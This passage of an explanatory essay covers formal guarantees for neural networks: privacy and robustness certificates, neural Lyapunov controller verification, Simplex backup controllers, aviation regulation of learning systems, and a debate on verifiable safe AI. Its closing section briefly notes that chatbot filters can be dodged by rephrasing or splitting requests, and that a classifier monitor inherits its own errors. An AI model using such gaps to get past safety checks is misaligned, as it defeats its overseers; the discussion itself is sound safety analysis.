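| Tight Lipschitz bound | Output changes by at most 10 times the change in input | 145 million weights | 21.2% instead of 39.4% | No extra tokens |
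| Loose Lipschitz bound | The same, with a factor of $10^{264}$ | 145 million weights | None | 4 times as many tokens |
| Interval training, $r=8/255$ | The answer stays correct on 35% of test images | Small image classifier | About 50% instead of over 90% | Roughly twice as much per update |

None of these proofs needs ideal weights, an approximation error or a model of a plant. The clearest case is the privacy proof, which needs a limit on each example's gradient, a known amount of noise and random batches, all set by the engineer. It holds for any loss, architecture and data, even if training diverges. The guarantee applies to the noisy gradient, so it also applies to anything later computed from that gradient without using the data again. *DP-Muon* (2026) relies on this to feed a private gradient into Muon without a new privacy analysis.

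Unlike the networks in Patil's benchmark, VaultGemma met its proof's conditions during training, provided that the code was correct. Correctness can't be assumed, since *JAX-Privacy* warns that the parts of a private training program depend so closely on one another that they are hard to audit in existing libraries.

A proof can hold for networks of any size but stop being useful for large ones, as the Lipschitz bound did. The privacy guarantee remains useful, but the noise it requires grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is probably one reason the best private models are small. Among the tools of adaptive control, projection is the easiest to scale because its proof does not involve the plant (the system being controlled), and a larger computer does not improve knowledge of the plant.

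The proofs apply to larger networks partly because they guarantee less about behaviour. A model with random weights is perfectly private, and a network that gives the same answer to every question has a Lipschitz constant of zero, though neither is useful. A private language model can repeat dangerous advice that appears in thousands of documents. A certified classifier can still misread a road sign that is tilted or covered in snow, because such changes alter many pixels by far more than 3%. Its proofs also cover only the images that someone has checked.

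## Verifying a network after ordinary training

An engineer can train a controller network with Adam or any other optimiser, freeze its weights, and then try to prove that the controller keeps the plant stable, instead of building the proof into the learning rule. The proof still requires a Lyapunov function, which can be a second trained network.

### Training a controller and a Lyapunov function together

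Chang, Roohi and Gao first presented the usual procedure in 2019 and set it out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020). For a plant that moves in discrete steps from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, it goes as follows.

1. The engineer chooses a box of states around the target and starts from a simple linear controller that works for small motions.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and $V$ together on a sample of states. The loss is $\max\{0,\;V(x_{t+1})-(1-\kappa)V(x_t)\}$, which is zero if $V$ falls by at least a fraction $\kappa$ in one step.
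3. A search program looks for a state in the box where $V$ does not fall enough.
4. If it finds one, the engineer adds that state to the training data and returns to step 2.
5. When the search finds nothing more, a verifier tries to prove that no such state exists anywhere in the box.

Chang and colleagues used a general-purpose equation solver for both the search and the proof. Their controllers were almost always linear, so usually only $V$ was a neural network. For a pendulum, training took 26 seconds and the solver took less than one second. For a two-link robot, training took 6,000 seconds and the solver took 458 seconds. They also had to relax the conditions slightly for the robot to avoid numerical problems.

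Some of these results have not held up. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the trained controllers are not guaranteed to give the command that holds the plant at the target. The plant may therefore leave the target, so the guarantee of convergence is unsound.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, greatly reduced the computation the procedure needs. During training, they search for violations by gradient ascent, which is fast but can miss some, and they run the verifier only afterward. They also build $V$ to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights, so the verifier only has to prove that $V$ decreases.

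They also enlarge the region that the proof covers. Even if $V$ falls everywhere in the box, a state near a corner could step outside, where the proof doesn't apply. Earlier methods therefore certified only the largest level set of $V$ that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues instead verify that, for every state in the box, either $V(x_t)\ge\rho$, or $V$ falls enough and the next state is still in the box. This certifies the whole part of the box where $V<\rho$.

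They illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional plant that obeys $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t$, with $V=\|x\|^2$ and a box from $-1$ to 1 on each axis. The older method certifies a disc of area 3.14, while the new one certifies the entire box, of area 4. With six state variables, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box.

Yang and colleagues also found a mistake in the code behind a 2023 result by Wu and colleagues for a six-variable aircraft model. The code was supposed to exclude only states where every variable was close to zero, but it excluded states where any variable was, so the verifier checked a much smaller region than the paper claimed. Training no longer succeeded once the mistake was corrected. Readers of such a proof have to trust the code that defines the problem as well as the verifier.

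### Bound propagation on a small example

Yang and colleagues used the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains both techniques. The verifier has to show that a function $F$, which combines the plant, the controller and $V$, is positive for every state in a box.

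Suppose the state is a single number $x$ between 1 and 4, and that in one step $V$ falls by

$$F(x)=2.2-x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3).$$

The lowest value of $F$ is 0.2, at $x=2$ and $x=4$, so $V$ always falls. The verifier must prove this without trying every $x$. Bounding each term separately, as interval methods do, gives only $F\ge2.2-4+0-2=-3.8$.

Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the input $z$ lies between $\ell<0$ and $u>0$, then

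$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A lower bound on $F$ needs the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second, because the second has a minus sign. The result is

$$F(x)\ \ge\ 2.2-x+2\alpha(x-2)-\tfrac23(x-1).$$

The best choice is $\alpha=\tfrac56$, for which $x$ cancels out and the bound is $-0.47$. This is far better than $-3.8$, but it still does not prove that $F$ is positive.

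The verifier now splits the range at 2.5. In the lower half, $x-3$ is negative, so the second ReLU is exactly zero, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives $F\ge0.2$. In the upper half, the first ReLU is exactly $x-2$, and the upper line for the second ReLU is now $\tfrac23(x-2.5)$. This gives $F\ge1.53-x/3$, which is also at least 0.2. Both halves pass, so the proof is complete.

For a network with many layers, the verifier works backward from the output, and each box takes about as much computation as one backpropagation pass. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The main difficulty is the number of boxes. Dividing every axis into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for two state variables but 100 million for eight.

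Each box is also harder to verify in a larger network. Every ReLU whose input can have either sign loosens the bound, and $n$ such neurons can be on or off in up to $2^n$ combinations. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that verifying a Lyapunov function made of ReLUs is co-NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What engineers have verified

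The table shows some of the hardest published cases next to easy ones. The planar quadrotor is a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The version with lidar, a laser distance sensor, must estimate its own state, and the four estimation errors count as state variables.

| Source | Plant | State variables | Controller | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 4 layers of 8 neurons | 33 seconds |
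| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2 layers of 8, plus an estimator of the same size | 8.9 hours |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-link arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 53 minutes |

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) cut the two quadrotor times to 49 seconds and 0.8 hours. Like interval training of image classifiers, their method trains on the verifier's bounds, so the network becomes easier to verify as it learns. It also splits difficult boxes during training and passes them to the verifier. In the lidar case, the verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes when given these, but the case was still unfinished after 12 hours without them.

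The certified region for the lidar case had 164 times the volume of the region Yang and colleagues certified. Because the volume is eight-dimensional, the region is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It fills about 0.1% of a box that extends just 10 centimetres above and below the target height.

Continuous-time plants are harder to verify because the verifier has to bound products of $V$'s gradient and the plant's dynamics. Li and colleagues (2025) needed 21 hours to verify a controller for a cart and pole. For a six-variable quadrotor, they proved in 58 hours that the drone never leaves a certain set of states, but not that it reaches the target. For a 12-variable quadrotor, they simulated more than a million flights, all of which converged. This suggests that fewer than about three in a million of the starting states they sampled from would fail, but it doesn't guarantee that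 the drone will converge from any particular one.

Yarbrough and colleagues' program, *Hyperlyve*, divides the box into the regions where $V$ is exactly linear and checks each one separately. It verified an epidemic model with ten state variables in 77 seconds. That model had no learned controller, so the two-link arm is the more impressive result. The arm took almost an hour to verify, and its joints could start at most 22.5 degrees from the target.

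A neural $V$ does not always certify a larger region than a simple quadratic one. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers with 177 weights for two-variable plants. Training and verification together took a few minutes per controller. On a pendulum, their best neural $V$ certified a region 2.5 times as large on average as the quadratic $V$ did, but on a path-following vehicle the quadratic $V$ certified a region 2.3 times as large as the neural one did. Their proofs leave out a small zone around the target, where the decrease in $V$ is too small to verify reliably, so they show that the plant comes close to the target but not that it converges to it.

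All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the plant. Shi and colleagues state that they assume known dynamics. If the real drone is heavier than the modeled one, the theorem still holds for the model but does not apply to the real drone.

### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and supervise it. A monitor watches the plant and, if the state gets too close to a limit, hands control to a simple controller with its own stability proof. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system applies the same idea to a human pilot. Just before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

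For the scalar plant $\dot x=\theta^*x+u$, the point at which the monitor must switch to the backup depends on the actuator's limits, the bound on $\theta^*$, and the switching delay. Suppose the actuator can deliver commands only between $-3$ and 3, and $\theta^*$ is known to be at most 2.5. The backup is then guaranteed to bring the plant back only if $|x|$ is below $3/2.5=1.2$. If switching takes 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller might push at full strength in the wrong direction during that time, the monitor has to act by the time $|x|$ reaches 0.66. This puts nearly half of the recoverable range off limits to the learned controller. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, the monitor could switch as late as $|x|=1.08$.

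This argument holds even while the network is still learning, but it assumes that the state measurements are correct, the switch works in time, and the backup's proof fits the current plant. If damage raised $\theta^*$ to 4, the backup could recover only from states below 0.75, and a switch at 0.66 could come too late.

### Plants that change and plants that do not

Verifying a trained network gives stronger assurance than a stability proof for its learning rule if the plant does not change, the plant model is accurate, and the verifier can finish. The verifier's proof covers the network's actual weights and a stated set of starting states, whereas a proof about the learning rule of a deep network depends on unknown constants.

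If the plant changes within known limits, a fixed controller may be enough. For the scalar plant, the command $u=-5x$ with $V=\tfrac12x^2$ gives $\dot V=(\theta^*-5)x^2$, so one proof covers every $\theta^*$ below 5. For a neural controller, the verifier can treat an uncertain parameter as another input, although this adds a dimension to the search. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function over ranges of both states and plant parameters. Its controller depends on the parameters, so it needs measurements of them while the plant runs.

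An update law has the advantage when the change exceeds those limits but keeps the form the designer assumed. Suppose damage raises $\theta^*$ from 2 to 6. Under $u=-5x$, the error then doubles every 0.7 seconds, and the old proof no longer applies. Under the adaptive controller $u=-3x-\hat\theta x$ with an adaptation gain of 5, suppose the weight had settled at 1.45, as in the earlier example, and $x$ was 0.01 when the damage occurred. The error grows to 0.69, at which point the weight has reached 3, and then shrinks to zero. An aircraft might not survive that temporary growth in error. The designer has to know how far $\theta^*$ can jump to bound the growth in advance.

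Such a guarantee can be meaningful when only a few weights are adjustable. A deep network with an update law for every layer can in principle adapt to more kinds of change, but its guarantee again depends on unknown constants. Neural-Fly compromises by freezing the deep network and adjusting only a few weights in flight, which makes it attractive for drones in changing wind. Neither kind of proof covers failures outside its assumptions, such as a broken sensor or a reversed control surface.

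### What aviation regulators accept

Civil aviation regulators have started with frozen networks. The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, addresses models trained before use and frozen at approval. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work together with one. The guidance does not permanently forbid learning in flight, but it gives applicants no accepted method for showing that a network is safe if its weights change in service.

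This guidance is the starting point for binding rules, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which also link the rulemaking to the EU's AI Act. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

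The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. Engineers can assess a learned system before deployment using much the same logic as for other software. A learning system would also need assurance while it operates.

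This caution exists because regulators approve a particular design based on tests and analysis, and testing one set of weights provides little evidence about the weights a week later. To approve a learning system, they would have to assess the update law and every set of weights it could reach. Continued learning reduced a stability margin in NASA's F-15 flights, so the concern is realistic.

Regulators could reasonably treat very small update laws differently. Ordinary autopilots contain integrators, which add up past error and store the total, and regulators have approved those for decades. An update law with one weight and a fixed limit on its size is closer to an integrator than to a network that keeps retraining. The applicant would still have to show that the aircraft is safe at every value the weight can take, but testing this is manageable with one weight.

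### Whether desired behaviour can be written as a specification

A controller's specification is short. The system must reach a target from certain starting states without leaving a given region. Some researchers want comparable proofs for general-purpose AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

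Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless, for instance, would require a more detailed and reliable model of what it does in a human body than anyone has. A more powerful prover would not remove this objection, because the difficulty is in stating what to prove.

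Supporters of the approach reply that a specification can cover a single task and rule out only the worst outcomes, without capturing everything people value. It could require an AI that manages a power grid to keep every voltage within limits, or an AI that writes software to prove that its program never reads memory it should not. Both requirements can be checked, and a proof that either was met would be valuable even if the AI were untrustworthy.

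A chatbot is much harder to verify because a rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" has no obvious mathematical form. A list of forbidden sentences would be easy to check, but a user could rephrase the request or split it into innocent-looking questions. Developers could instead train a second model to recognise harmful answers, then prove that the chatbot's answers always pass its check. This specification would be exact, but it would include all of the second model's mistakes.

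Critics of verification are more convincing about open-ended conversation, while supporters are more convincing about tasks where engineers can already define acceptable results. Even in those tasks, a specification can omit something important, as when the proof for NASA's F-15 did not include the pilot.
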